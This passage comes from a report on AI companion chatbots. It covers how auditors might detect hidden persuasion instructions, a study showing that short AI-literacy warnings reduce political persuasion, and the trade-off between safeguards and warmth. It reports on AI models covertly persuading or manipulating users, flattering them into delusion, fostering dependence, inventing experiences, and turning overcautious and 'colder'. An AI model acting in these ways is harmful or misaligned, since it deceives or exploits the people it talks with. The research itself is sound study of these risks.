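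Auditors could keep accounts for a year and use them as an ordinary person would, but this is slow and expensive. In a game, they would also have to play, because the blacksmith who praises basic income might not appear until three hours into the story. Auditors could also ask real users to donate conversations, as Chen and Hiniker did. However, users choose what to share, and their transcripts may contain other people's secrets, as Daniel's contain his brother's.

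A regulator with access to the company could read the characters' instructions and compare them with a sample of logs. That would quickly expose a hidden paragraph like the one in the basic-income experiment. But if the company had trained the opinion into the model, the instructions would not contain it, and the regulator would again have to rely on the characters' replies.

### Warnings and AI literacy

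Warnings are meant to make users harder to persuade, whatever the operator does. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a few sentences warning that language models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a model instructed to change their minds. One experiment, with 1,992 Americans, was about housing policy, and the other, with 1,216, covered 15 political questions.

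Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue made no significant difference beyond the general warning. People's overall trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them careful about the conversation without putting them off AI.

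The warning worked much better than the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment, which had only a small effect. This may be because the warning explained how a model might mislead people, while the labels indicated only that somebody had paid. But the experiments also differed in subject and in what they measured, so the wording may not be the cause.

It is less clear that a warning would protect Daniel from Ruth. The participants read it once, just before talking to an unfamiliar chatbot about politics, whereas Daniel would see it for the two-hundredth time before telling Ruth about his day, and might stop noticing it. A warning that appeared only when she mentioned a product or a candidate would be harder to ignore, but the operator would have to admit that she was doing so. Schools and phone makers have less reason to conceal this, though they cannot time a warning as well.

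Knowledge also protects users less against attachment than against an argument. Many users know that their companion is software and still worry about hurting it. Singh and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which sustained flattery can lead even an ideally rational user into delusion, and warnings about flattery are not enough to prevent this.

Warnings may also turn people away from good advice. If Ruth urges Daniel to see a doctor about chest pain, a warning that she may be manipulating him could do harm. Orchinik and Rand did not test how warnings affect helpful persuasion, and they call for research on how to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything.

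### The cost to people who want warmth

Some users would lose something they value if companions became more reserved. In their conference slides for *INTIMA* (2026), Kaffee and colleagues say that OpenAI's GPT5-mini sets stronger boundaries than the earlier o4-mini but that users criticise it as "colder". The leaderboard gives the two models almost the same score for reinforcing companionship, 80.5% and 80.8%, so people may notice a loss of warmth that hardly changes the score.

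The benchmarks have trouble distinguishing kindness from encouraging dependence. Singh and colleagues had to tell their judges to treat ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as neutral, and they suspect that this instruction caused much of the disagreement between the two judges. A company that focused only on lowering its score might train its model to offer a grieving widower a list of counsellors instead of sympathy.

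A cautious design could also spoil some of the good that companions do for people. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photo of the place. The companion recommended a restaurant, which she found, and then claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the companion had made up the visit, but she stopped feeling lonely. A ban on invented experiences would have prevented that exchange, along with many worse ones.

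Most of the safeguards in the table would take little away from such users. Daniel can enjoy Ruth's company just as much if she lets him go to bed and never sells him anything, and if the operator doesn't use what he confides in her for advertising. A few people may miss the jealous messages, but an adult who wants a possessive character could still choose one. The larger drawback would probably be financial, since an operator that gives up these sources of income may charge subscribers more.

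Stronger measures are harder to justify for adults. Knox and colleagues suggest that companions could encourage time with friends, develop a liking for time apart or bring the relationship to a planned end. A nudge towards his friends could be the kindest thing Ruth does for someone who has started skipping football, but hearing it every evening would be cruel to someone who is housebound and has outlived most of her friends. A planned ending could feel to her like another bereavement. Operators could offer these features as choices and test them on volunteers before making any the default. Operators have more reason to be strict with teenagers. In MIT Media Lab's tests, the rate at which models gave emotional support without encouraging dependence was 20 percentage points lower for teenagers than for adults.
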